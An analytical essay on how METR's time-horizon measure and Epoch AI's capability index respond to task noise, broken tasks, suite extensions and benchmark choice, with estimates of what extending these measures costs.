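METR estimated how much this matters in two ways. The simpler way was to count every task longer than eight hours as eight hours long, which cut recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. Some reduction was inevitable, since the change only shortened tasks. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so their long horizons did not come only from a few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated.

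The other method, SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), adds more noise to the already noisy task lengths. METR created 200 altered copies of the data at each of several noise levels, refitted the horizon for each copy and traced how the average horizon grew with the noise. It then extrapolated that trend back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

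This figure is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as it thought the data already contained, some noisy copies of the data gave the same horizon as before and others gave one 150% longer. METR could not rule out any true reduction from zero to 60%. The adjustment still brought the different curves closer together. The single-slope estimate fell by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, which suggests that it was less sensitive to noise.

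The corrections for failed attempts and for noise roughly offset each other. Applying one after the other to Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon would give about 10 to 11 hours. This result is rough because both corrections concern the same task lengths and may not combine so simply. Still, it suggests that correcting only one of the errors could make the estimate less accurate.

Doubling times are much more robust, moving by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. If all the tasks are really 40% longer than METR thought, horizons of 3 and 12 hours become 4.2 and 16.8. The second is still four times the first, so there are still two doublings over the same number of months. This holds only if the percentage error is similar at every task length. If METR had overestimated just the longest tasks, only the newest models' horizons would be too long.

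### Broken tasks and high reliability

Broken tasks, on which even a correct solution fails, create a false ceiling, like the faulty questions on MMLU.

The table shows how broken tasks affect the horizons of a model with a true horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6, if the same share of tasks is broken at every length. Each horizon is the task length at which the model's actual success rate would cross the given level.

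| Share of broken tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 1 hour 37 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 2% | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 26 minutes | None |
| 10% | 6 hours 11 minutes | 43 minutes | None |

When 10% of tasks are broken, the 50% horizon falls by less than a quarter, but the 80% horizon falls by more than half. The curve is flatter at high success rates, so the same drop in success rate corresponds to a larger change in task length. When 2% of tasks are broken, the model can't succeed 99% of the time at any length, so there is no 99% horizon.

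Broken tasks can affect a fitted logistic curve differently, because the curve has no ceiling below 100%. Failures on broken short tasks count as failures on easy tasks, so they flatten the curve. This can raise a strong model's 50% horizon while lowering its 80% horizon. When METR turned Claude Opus 4.6's short-task failures into successes, the opposite happened, with the 50% horizon falling and the 80% horizon rising. Broken long tasks lower the 50% horizon, so the net effect depends on how long the broken tasks are.

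A 99% horizon would be hard to measure even with a suite that had very few faults. On 300 suitable tasks, a model that succeeds 99% of the time fails about three. If two of the tasks were broken, it would fail about five, and its measured success rate would fall to 98.3%. With a slope of 0.6, that would cut the estimated 99% horizon by about 45%. TH1.1 has fewer than 300 tasks at all lengths combined.

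METR also publishes 80% horizons, which it calculates from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizons. METR (2026) acknowledges that this curve has only two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon and the slope, so it can't fit high and low success rates separately. Better results on tasks that a model usually fails can therefore lower its 80% horizon.

Suppose a model solves 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is eight hours and its 80% horizon is two hours. A new version solves 40% of the 32-hour tasks and does as well as before on the others. If the three groups count equally, the fitted 50% horizon rises to 13 hours, but the 80% horizon falls to about 1 hour 25 minutes. Someone looking only at the 80% horizons would conclude that the model had become less reliable.

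There is also disagreement about whether published 80% horizons are too high or too low. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are about ten times too high because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. On this argument, hard tasks lower the horizon more than easy tasks raise it, so a horizon for a task of typical difficulty overstates what a model can do reliably across all tasks.

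That argument is weaker because METR fits its curve to results on all tasks, hard and easy, not only typical ones, so much of the variation already shows up as a flatter slope. One of METR's alternative methods also counts against a tenfold error. It assumes no overall curve and estimates the success rate at each length from tasks of similar length. This gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 7 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, almost the same as the 1 hour 10 minutes from the standard curve. Most of METR's other corrections raise the 80% horizon, some by up to 100%, so for tasks like those in the suite the published figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

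## Testing whether the additions changed the trend

Adding tests to a series can change its trend even if the pace of AI progress stays the same. If the new tests make only the newest models look stronger than they are, the trend line through all the models becomes steeper and progress looks faster than it is.

### Changing one thing at a time

An update usually adds tests and models and extends the end date at the same time. Researchers can separate the effects of these changes by refitting the series several times, making only one of the changes each time.

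| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Same models, with and without all the new tests | How much the new tests changed the trend |
| Same models, leaving out one benchmark or task family at a time | Whether the trend depends on a single test |
| Old models' values before and after the update | Whether the scale itself moved |

Leaving out all the new tests works only for models that the old tests can still measure. Without its hardest benchmarks, the ECI would give Claude Fable 5.2 no value, because a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. For the strongest models, leaving out one test at a time is more practical.

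Each refit should produce a trend as well as a value for each model, because one can change without the other. For time horizons, the doubling time between two models is:

doubling time = months between releases ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

Suppose two models came out a year apart and have horizons of one hour and eight hours, so the doubling time is four months. If new tasks raise both horizons by half, to 1.5 and 12 hours, the doubling time stays at four months. If they raise only the later model's horizon, to 12 hours, the doubling time falls to 3.3 months.

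### Old models on an updated index

The table compares Epoch AI's index values from around the end of 2025 with its September 2026 values. In between, Epoch AI refitted the index with about nine months of new scores.

| Model | Release | End of 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 91.4 | 96.0 | +4.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 113.6 | 113.6 | 0.0 |
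| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 | 136.6 | +0.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 142.7 | +0.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 | 141.8 | +0.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 147.1 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 150.3 | 149.6 | −0.7 |

Only LLaMA-7B moved by a point or more in the table, and the update barely changed the trend. From GPT-4 to o1-mini, the index rose by 7.1 points a year on the old values and 6.9 on the new ones. From o1-mini to GPT-5.1, it rose by 11.8 points a year on the old values and 11.1 on the new ones. The later rate was therefore 1.7 times the earlier one on the old values and 1.6 times on the new ones.

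This test is easier to pass than it looks, because the scores of models between the two fixed anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, can't change much. The score of LLaMA-7B, which is far below both, changed the most, and later updates could also change the scores of the best models of late 2026 by several points. The ratio between two slopes is safer to report than either slope, because it stays the same if an update stretches the whole scale.

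Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the best score would have risen from o1-mini's 136.6 to about 167 by November 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The extra seven points could be a real speed-up, but they depend on the few benchmarks hard enough to measure such a strong model. If the interval around Claude Fable 5.2's score is about ten points wide, the average pace since o1-mini could be between 15 and 20 points a year.

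### Why METR's doubling time fell

METR's published doubling times have fallen from about seven months to about half that, but they cover different models as well as different tasks.

| Task suite | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| TH1 | 2024 to early 2025 | 3 to 5 months |
| TH1.1 | 2024 and 2025 | About 4 months |
| TH1.1 | 2025 only | About 3 months |
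| TH1.1 and TH2 | Up to November 2026 | About 3.6 months |

Most of the drop in doubling time from seven months to four comes from the choice of period. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR had already noted in its original study that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but that estimate was based on only six models. TH1.1 gave a similar figure for 2024 and 2025 using more models.

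The tasks also affected the doubling time. On TH1, METR gave the November 2023 version of GPT-4 a horizon of nine minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just over two years later, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That is a doubling time of about 4.9 months. On TH1.1, GPT-4's horizon fell to four minutes, while Metavert lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, so the doubling time between the same two models is about four months.

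The change in tasks therefore shortened this doubling time by almost a fifth, although METR also redid most of the runs. METR added long tasks to measure strong models better, but Claude Opus 4.5's horizon hardly changed. The trend became steeper nearly all because the weaker, older model's horizon fell by more than half, which a comparison of only recent models would not have shown.

In the update that introduced TH2, Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons across the two suites double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold each year. A rough check using only the end points gives a slightly slower pace of one doubling every four months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025, and the best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026, which is five doublings in about 20 months.

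Over a period this long, errors in the new task lengths have a fairly small effect on the doubling time. If the TH2 tasks were half as long as METR thinks, the 27-hour horizon would be 13.5 hours, and the doubling time calculated from these end points would rise from about four months to about five.

Over shorter periods, mixing results from different suites can be very misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on TH1.1 in February 2026. Growth from 12 to 27 hours in nine months would be a doubling every 7.7 months, as if progress had slowed to half its usual pace. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time is 3.8 months if the starting point is 5.3 hours, and horizons have shrunk if it is 66 hours. A fair comparison would also measure Claude Opus 4.6 on the new tasks.

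### How much a few tasks can matter

Leaving out the public tasks, including the five from RE-Bench, cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. The effect on the trend depends on how many other models are in the fit. If METR fits a line to nine models released three months apart and the doubling time is four months, cutting the newest model's horizon by 40% raises the doubling time to 4.3 months. If the fit has only five models covering one year and a doubling time of three months, the same cut raises it to 3.5 months.

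Some corrections affect only the newest models. When METR adjusted for noise in task lengths, 50% horizons changed little for models before Claude Opus 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 36%. An adjustment like this makes recent progress look slower without changing the earlier part of the trend. Dropping the 66 very short tasks, or removing the weights that limit the influence of large task families, had a smaller effect, changing METR's results by less than 10%.

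The very short tasks matter more for the trend since 2019, because they are the only ones that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do. METR acknowledges that the error bars become very wide without them. It also argues that the slope would be similar whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. But a line through only GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would give a doubling time of 5.7 months at half a second and 7.2 months at three seconds. METR's result varies less than this only because its line also has to fit all the models in between.

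#### Training on similar tasks

Critics have also argued that developers could raise their models' horizons by training them on problems similar to METR's tasks. In 2025, the best models' horizons depended heavily on just 14 tasks whose topics were public, so a company could do this, perhaps without meaning to influence METR's results.

METR found that most models do about as well on the private tasks alone, although many recent models have somewhat lower 80% horizons. Refitting the original data with only the fully private tasks and the very short tasks gives a doubling time of roughly eight months instead of seven, with much wider error bars.

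These checks are good evidence against memorised answers, but they can't rule out that training on similar software problems inflated the results, because such training would improve results on private tasks as well as public ones. METR largely concedes this point. Developers can train on any automatically graded task, so a suite that doesn't overestimate real-world ability would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which METR considers hard to achieve.

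#### Errors that grow with task length

METR's trend is less sensitive to errors in its estimates of how long tasks take humans. The original tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the error grew gradually with task length, until the longest tasks looked twice as long as they should compared with the shortest, it would add one doubling to the 13 and change the doubling time by less than 10%.

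The defence is weaker for recent progress. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes fewer than five doublings, so the same mistake would account for about a fifth of the measured growth. Tom Cunningham of METR points out that if the estimated times for the longer tasks are too high or too low as a group, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

#### Tasks from other fields

A larger change to the suite, such as adding a new field, could matter far more than any single task. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work in a follow-up study, models' time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Their horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. A model with an eight-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about 5 to 12 minutes on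 such tasks.

Adding many screen-based tasks to the suite would therefore make horizons fall sharply, even for models that had not changed. If METR added them only at the longest lengths, the horizons of strong models would fall most, and the trend would flatten. Using mainly software tasks avoids this, but the resulting doubling time describes progress on software tasks rather than on work in general.

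Even within software, changing the source of the tasks can change the trend. Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified and found that horizons also grew exponentially, but with a shorter doubling time. They think the difference comes from how that benchmark's annotators estimated human times. METR also notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance jobs, although expensive jobs presumably take longer.

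Horizons on companies' own work may be much shorter still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons implied by models' ECI values with figures from OpenAI and Google. The implied horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, though the exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison uses predicted horizons rather than ones METR measured. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict, and a difference in growth rates would be a more serious problem for the trend than a constant gap.

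### Which benchmarks the index includes

An index's trend depends on which benchmarks it includes and how much each one counts. Suppose five benchmarks each imply that the best models gained 10 points in a year, and a sixth implies 16. If they all count equally, the average gain is 11 points. Splitting the sixth benchmark into two similar halves raises the average to 11.7, because its results now count twice. Leaving it out lowers the average to 10.

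Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, randomly dropping some benchmarks each time, to see how much the choice of benchmarks mattered. The table shows their results in index points, converted at the rate of 23.8 points per unit from the earlier comparison.

| Data | Units per year | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks, models from 2023 onwards | 0.55 | 13.1 |
| Random benchmarks left out, median | 0.54 | 12.9 |
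| Random benchmarks left out, 95% range | 0.43 to 0.64 | 10.2 to 15.2 |
| All benchmarks, including models before 2023 | 0.42 | 10.0 |

The trend was fairly robust to random omissions, and starting the series earlier changed it more than a typical set of omissions did. Ho and colleagues consider the early data less reliable because only a handful of models date from before 2023. Anyone who quotes a single rate still needs to give the period it covers.

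To detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share, researchers need to leave out whole groups, such as all the mathematics tests or all the tests added in the past year, rather than tests chosen at random. Ho and colleagues made one comparison of this kind, between benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a score and those on which none had. They used only tests from 2024 onwards so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units, or about three index points, higher on the first group.

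The gap is in the direction one would expect if developers optimise for the benchmarks they report, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps almost as large. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, so the result isn't statistically significant. With fewer than 20 benchmarks, though, the test could easily have missed a real difference of two or three points, which is about two months of progress at 14 points a year.

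#### Choosing tests because models fail them

New tests have to be hard for current models, but choosing them for their difficulty can bias the trend. Suppose a model would normally score 25% on each of several new benchmarks, but bad luck gives it 15% on one. That benchmark looks the hardest, so the people maintaining an index are more likely to add it. With a slope of 0.21, its estimated difficulty is about three points too high. Later models won't have the same bad luck, so they will look about three points more able than they are.

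One such linking error raises the scores of all later models equally, so it creates a single jump rather than a permanently steeper trend. If the error recurs with each new generation of benchmarks, say every 18 months, it adds two points a year to the trend. Running the old models again after choosing the benchmark would remove the part of the error that comes from luck. It wouldn't help if the benchmark happens to test an unusual weakness that developers soon fix.

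A time horizon can have a similar bias. METR says it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. It tries to make them equally fair to people and models, but acknowledges that some selection bias is possible. If current models could do half of all eight-hour tasks, but METR mainly chose ones they failed, their horizons would be measured at less than eight hours. The next models could then appear to improve unusually fast just by overcoming the weaknesses those tasks exposed.

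#### Indices for single subjects

Building a separate index for a subject is one way to find out whether it is driving the general trend. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI did this for mathematics by combining models' answers to individual questions from several tests, including MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. It estimated each question's difficulty and slope separately, then gave the two anchor models the same values as on the ECI.

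Using individual questions avoids the splitting problem, because dividing a test in two doesn't change the number of questions. The matching anchors make the trends easier to compare, but they mean that both indices must show the same 20-point gain between those two models. The indices can therefore differ in pace only before, between and after the anchors' release dates, and a subject in which models had improved very little would still show the full 20 points.

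### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Several analyses have found that AI progress accelerated in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best models' abilities over time and estimated from the data when the slope changed. In the best fit, it changed in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 index points a year. This is 1.95 times as fast, just below the factor of two they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration.

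They also tested the method on simulated data. When the speed of progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. With a 38% false-positive rate, a detection would multiply the odds that an acceleration had happened by only about 2.6, even if the method never missed a real one.

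The simulations also left out a possible cause of false alarms, which is that real benchmarks arrive unevenly. The simulated benchmarks became harder at a steady rate, but of the 39 real ones that Ho and colleagues list, 16 came out in 2022 or earlier, 21 came out after April 2024, and only two came out in between. The measured acceleration therefore begins close to the point where newer benchmarks replace older ones, and an error in linking the two groups could make the acceleration look larger or smaller than it was. Ho and colleagues reported how leaving out benchmarks affected the overall trend, but not how it affected the ratio between the two slopes, which this claim depends on.

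Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon, which doesn't link benchmarks through common models, also accelerated. This makes it less likely that linking error alone explains the ECI's acceleration. But the time horizon accelerated much less and six months later, by 40% in October 2024 compared with 90% in April 2024 for the ECI. Both measures also include many programming tasks, so they could share other biases.

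Epoch AI tested the claim more thoroughly in April 2026 with four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinitely steep, and checked how well each curve predicted the performance of models released over the following six months. It also repeated the analysis with individual models left out. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others.

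The exception, WeirdML V2, is the only one of the four that comes from a single benchmark, so it covers the whole period without linking different tests. A single straight line fitted it best. This could mean that new tests exaggerated the acceleration in the other three. Another possible explanation is that recent training helped less with WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace harder to detect.

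The evidence for some acceleration in mathematics and programming is good, but the size and shape of that acceleration are much less certain. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves predicted the data about equally well, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's data can't separate steady exponential growth from faster growth. Epoch AI also checked its result by leaving out individual models, but this doesn't show how much the result depends on individual benchmarks.

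For early 2026, the result also depends on the success rate used for the horizon. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on or slightly below it at 80%. We would expect this pattern if the fitted curve was too flat and made the 50% horizon too long. A real acceleration should eventually raise both horizons.

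### The 2026 acceleration at Anthropic

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on its internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but reasonable changes to the method gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

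The result depends partly on which models are in the fit. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only public models, the data could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old pace. The internal models make that explanation harder to defend.

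The ratio may also be inflated because, as METR warned, Anthropic's earlier progress had been comparatively slow. Suppose Anthropic's models had been improving by 10 points a year and the best models from all companies by 14. If Anthropic's models then improved by 19 points a year, that would be 1.9 times Anthropic's old pace but only about 1.4 times the earlier pace of the best models overall.

It is much harder to tell how far the result depends on recently added tests. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are internal, so outsiders can't leave them out one at a time and refit the index. METR also warned that overfitting to benchmarks may have raised its estimate. The choice of index could matter too. Todd reported that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on the ECI's existing trend, whereas Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A commenter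 disputed the comparison, arguing that both figures came from the same Anthropic data.

METR, which had evidence beyond the index, separately judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said that a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 wouldn't be surprising. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Without revealing any test questions, Anthropic could make the claim easier to check by publishing how the 1.9 figure changes when it leaves out each group of benchmarks in turn, and when it leaves out all the benchmarks added since October 2025.

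## Counting what each extension costs and how long it lasts

Extending a task suite gets more expensive each time, because people as well as models have to work through the longer tasks. An ability index avoids that expense, but somebody still has to build hard benchmarks and run models on them. Models also quickly become too capable for either kind of test to measure, so it's hard to judge whether a new test is worth its price without knowing how many months it will stay useful.

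### What a long task costs

David Rein of METR told AXRP that writing tasks was still the most expensive and difficult part of the work in late 2025. The requirements in *Bounty*, an earlier METR call for outside contributions, suggest why. METR wanted tasks that would take a professional at least six hours, and some that would take more than 20. Contributors also had to supply the files, a scoring method and examples of how people had performed.

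A task also has to work reliably before it is useful for measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR concluded that setting a limit from testing alone would require more hard, "production-ready" tasks.

#### Paying people

The cost of timing people on one task is roughly:

cost = k·w·L/p

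Here k is the number of successful attempts METR wants, w is the hourly pay, L is the task's length in hours, and p is the share of attempts that succeed. Getting k successes takes k/p attempts on average. The formula assumes that failed attempts last as long as successful ones.

Suppose METR wants three successes on a 40-hour task, pays $100 an hour, and half of all attempts succeed. It needs six attempts, or 240 hours of work, which cost $24,000. If people who fail give up halfway through on average, the cost falls to $18,000. If only a quarter of attempts succeed and the failures last the full 40 hours, it rises to $48,000.

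A success rate of one half is realistic. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 286 of 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. People spent 2,529 hours on all the study's baselines, nearly all of it on these 558 attempts, because the other tasks took only seconds. The average attempt therefore lasted about four and a half hours, but METR paid for almost nine hours of work per success.

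At $100 an hour, 2,529 hours would cost about $250,000. Rein roughly guessed that the HCAST baselines alone cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. Three successes on each of thirty 40-hour tasks would cost $720,000.

Pay varies a lot. Lee gives METR's minimum as $50 an hour, which would halve the cost of the 40-hour task to $12,000. METR's job advert *Contractor Software Engineers* offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. If all three successful people earned the full bonus, the same task would cost $42,000.

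#### Finding people

Even with enough money, it may be hard to find people to attempt the longest tasks. A 160-hour task takes four working weeks, and a single attempt costs at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would accept, since many would have to leave their jobs. Rein expects longer tasks to need more specialised people, who cost more. He also expects more attempts to fail. Costs would then grow faster than task length. If doubling a task from 40 to 80 hours cut the success rate from 50% to 40%, each successful baseline would cost two and a half times as much.

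People are also becoming less willing to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers were refusing to join a METR experiment for this reason. They believe that METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who took part. The experiment measured how much AI speeds developers up, so it is only indirect evidence about baselines. But METR has the same difficulty with its HCAST baselines, because it rejects attempts in which people used forbidden AI tools, and it records their screens and audio to check.

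Letting people use AI would make recruitment easier and attempts shorter. METR allowed it on RE-Bench, according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*. But if METR allowed it everywhere, a task's length would depend on the AI tools available when somebody timed it. The same task might count as 40 hours with one year's tools and 20 hours with the next year's, so models' horizons measured on newer tasks would look too short compared with those measured on older tasks.

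#### Running and checking models

Model runs are cheaper than human attempts, but METR has to pay for them again with every new model. Rein said METR had been limiting runs to about 8 million tokens, and a run on one of the longer tasks cost at most a tenth of what it cost to pay an expert to do it. If that ratio also held for the 40-hour task, where one human attempt costs $4,000, a run would cost at most $400 and six runs at most $2,400. After ten models, the runs could cost as much as the baselines.

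Staff time is probably the tighter limit. METR says that the roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation should take about a day, but that the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and suspicious runs need review. METR doesn't have the capacity to measure every notable model. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were among the recent models without a published horizon.

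### What a new benchmark costs

Ho and colleagues call their method of fitting an index "extremely cheap to implement". The Bayesian version needs more computing, but Epoch AI shortened the fitting by first running a small trial to learn how the unknown values depend on one another.

Linking benchmarks is cheap because it uses existing scores, and someone else has usually paid experts to write the questions and check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, offered $500,000 in prizes for questions, enough to pay for baselines on about twenty 40-hour tasks.

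The cost of running common models depends on the kind of benchmark. Running eight common models on a new benchmark of 300 questions would cost $2,400 if each answer cost a dollar. Running them once on each of fifty 40-hour tasks, at $400 a run, would cost $160,000. An index that relies on long agent tasks therefore avoids the cost of human baselines but not the cost of model runs.

Developers pay for many of the runs. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement in September 2026, Anthropic gave it the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on earlier trends, and ran only a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. Using a developer's results saves an evaluator a great deal of money, but the developer then decides how to run most of the tests.

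### How long a benchmark lasts

A benchmark is most useful while the best models score between about 20% and 80%. The time they take to cross that range is:

useful life = 2 ln 4/(αv)

The slope α is measured per index point, and v is the number of index points that the best models gain each year. At 14 points a year, a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI, lasts about 11 months, and one with a slope of 0.08, like WeirdML, lasts about 30 months. At 20 points a year, these figures fall to 8 and 21 months.

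Some of this life passes while the benchmark is being built. Suppose its developers aim for questions on which the best model scores 20%, then take six months to finish, during which the best models gain seven index points. With a slope of 0.21, the best score is 52% on the day of release and reaches 80% about five months later. With a slope of 0.08, the best score at release is 30%. Developers who want a steep benchmark therefore need to make it too hard for the models they have when they start.

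However, a gentle slope makes each score less informative. With noise of 10 percentage points, a score of 50% gives a model's ability to within about 1.9 index points on the steeper benchmark and 5 points on the gentler one. Matching the precision of one steep benchmark would take about seven gentle ones, if their errors were independent. Gentle benchmarks are therefore useful for linking old models to much newer ones, but ranking the leading models precisely takes many of them. Epoch AI said the main limit on its study of whether progress had accelerated was the shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of model releases.

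The ECI requires four scores between 10% and 90%, which gives a rough minimum for how many new benchmarks it needs. If the slope is 0.21, the best models cross that range in about 18 months, so keeping four benchmarks in range would take two or three new ones a year. If the slope is 0.08, it would take about one a year.

### How long a longer suite lasts

Adding longer tasks, rather than more tasks, keeps a time horizon measure useful for longer. TH1.1 added more long tasks without increasing the maximum task length, and within a few months of its release in January 2026 METR was calling it nearly saturated.

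Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, making the longest tasks eight times longer keeps the measure usable for three more doublings, or about 11 months. The table shows how the cost of baselines grows with each such extension, assuming three successes per task, pay of $100 an hour and a success rate of 50%.

| Task length | Baselines for one task | Baselines for thirty tasks | One attempt at 40 hours a week |
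|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | $3,000 | $90,000 | Less than a day |
| 40 hours | $24,000 | $720,000 | 1 week |
| 320 hours | $192,000 | $5.8 million | 8 weeks |

The extension in each row adds about as much useful life as the one before and costs eight times as much. A steep benchmark also lasts about 11 months, but the index's method doesn't make the next benchmark eight times as expensive. The cost of the next benchmark depends on how hard it is to find questions that models fail and experts can check.

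Lee estimated in April 2026 that adding tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours would keep METR's measure useful for "at least a couple more years", assuming that horizons double every six or seven months. At that pace, horizons would grow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 160 hours in about two years, but at 3.6 months per doubling they would get there in just over one. The suite would probably become unreliable before horizons reached 160 hours. On TH1.1 the limit was 16 hours, about half the length of the longest tasks. If the limit on the extended suite were also half, or 80 hours, horizons would reach it in about ten months at the faster pace.

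Time eventually becomes a constraint as well as budget. If a suite's longest tasks have to be about twice the horizon it measures, METR would need 600-hour tasks once horizons reached 300 hours, which would take about a year starting from 27 hours in November 2026. A person working full-time needs about 3.6 months to finish a 600-hour task, and horizons would double in that time. METR could start timing people early, but it would have to guess which tasks will still be useful when they finish.

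### Ways to cut the cost

#### Estimating times instead of measuring them

An expert's estimate might take an hour instead of 240, but experts may misjudge all the long tasks in the same direction.

METR could reduce that risk by estimating how long every task takes and timing people on a random sample. Timing six of the thirty 40-hour tasks would cost $144,000 instead of $720,000. If those six took twice as long as estimated on average, METR could double its estimates for the other 24. If the errors were as large as those METR found on its existing tasks, this correction would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.6. That is a large error in a time horizon, but it amounts to less than three months of progress at the current pace. The sample would have to include tasks that people often fail, or the correction would apply only to the easier tasks.

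How accurate the human times need to be depends on the question. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, uncertainty about human times barely affected doubling times but affected the horizons much more. Estimated human times may therefore be good enough to tell whether progress is speeding up, as long as their errors don't grow with task length, but they are a poor basis for saying that a model can do 27 hours of work.

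Language models can make the estimates even cheaper. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used one to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need without AI help, and found that a single curve closely fitted the horizons of models from June 2023 to February 2026. But the close fit doesn't confirm how long the horizons are, because doubling every estimated time would leave the fit unchanged.

#### Using fewer baselines

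Collecting one success per task instead of three would reduce the cost of the 40-hour task from $24,000 to $8,000. METR could also spend the savings on more tasks, which would help with another source of error, the large differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

The best number of timed successes per task depends on what a task costs to write and what each success costs. Suppose the error from a single timed success is as large as the typical difference in difficulty between tasks of equal length. A fixed budget then gives the most precise horizon with about √(T/c) successes per task, where T is the cost of writing a task and c is the cost of one success. If a 40-hour task costs $32,000 to write and $8,000 per success, the formula gives two successes per task. For a 320-hour task with the same writing cost, each success costs $64,000, and the formula gives less than one.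 METR would do best to get a single success on some of those tasks and rely on estimates for the rest.

#### Using work that people have already done

Finished projects could supply both tasks and a record of how long they took. Rein mentioned collecting tasks from existing work as one way to keep the method affordable, and such tasks would also be more realistic. Someone would still have to adapt them so that a program could run and score them.

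The recorded times would come from people who already knew the project. When METR tried real tasks from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. If that ratio held for larger jobs, a job that took maintainers 40 hours would take newcomers 200 to 720 hours. METR would have to correct the maintainers' times before combining them with its usual ones, and the range is too wide for one standard correction to work.

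#### Having AI write the tasks

AI could reduce the cost of writing tasks, but it is not yet good at designing whole evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of the model-designed evaluations in the November 2026 update useful. This result doesn't rule out using AI to build tasks to a researcher's specification, which is narrower work than deciding what is worth measuring and closer to the programming that models already do well.

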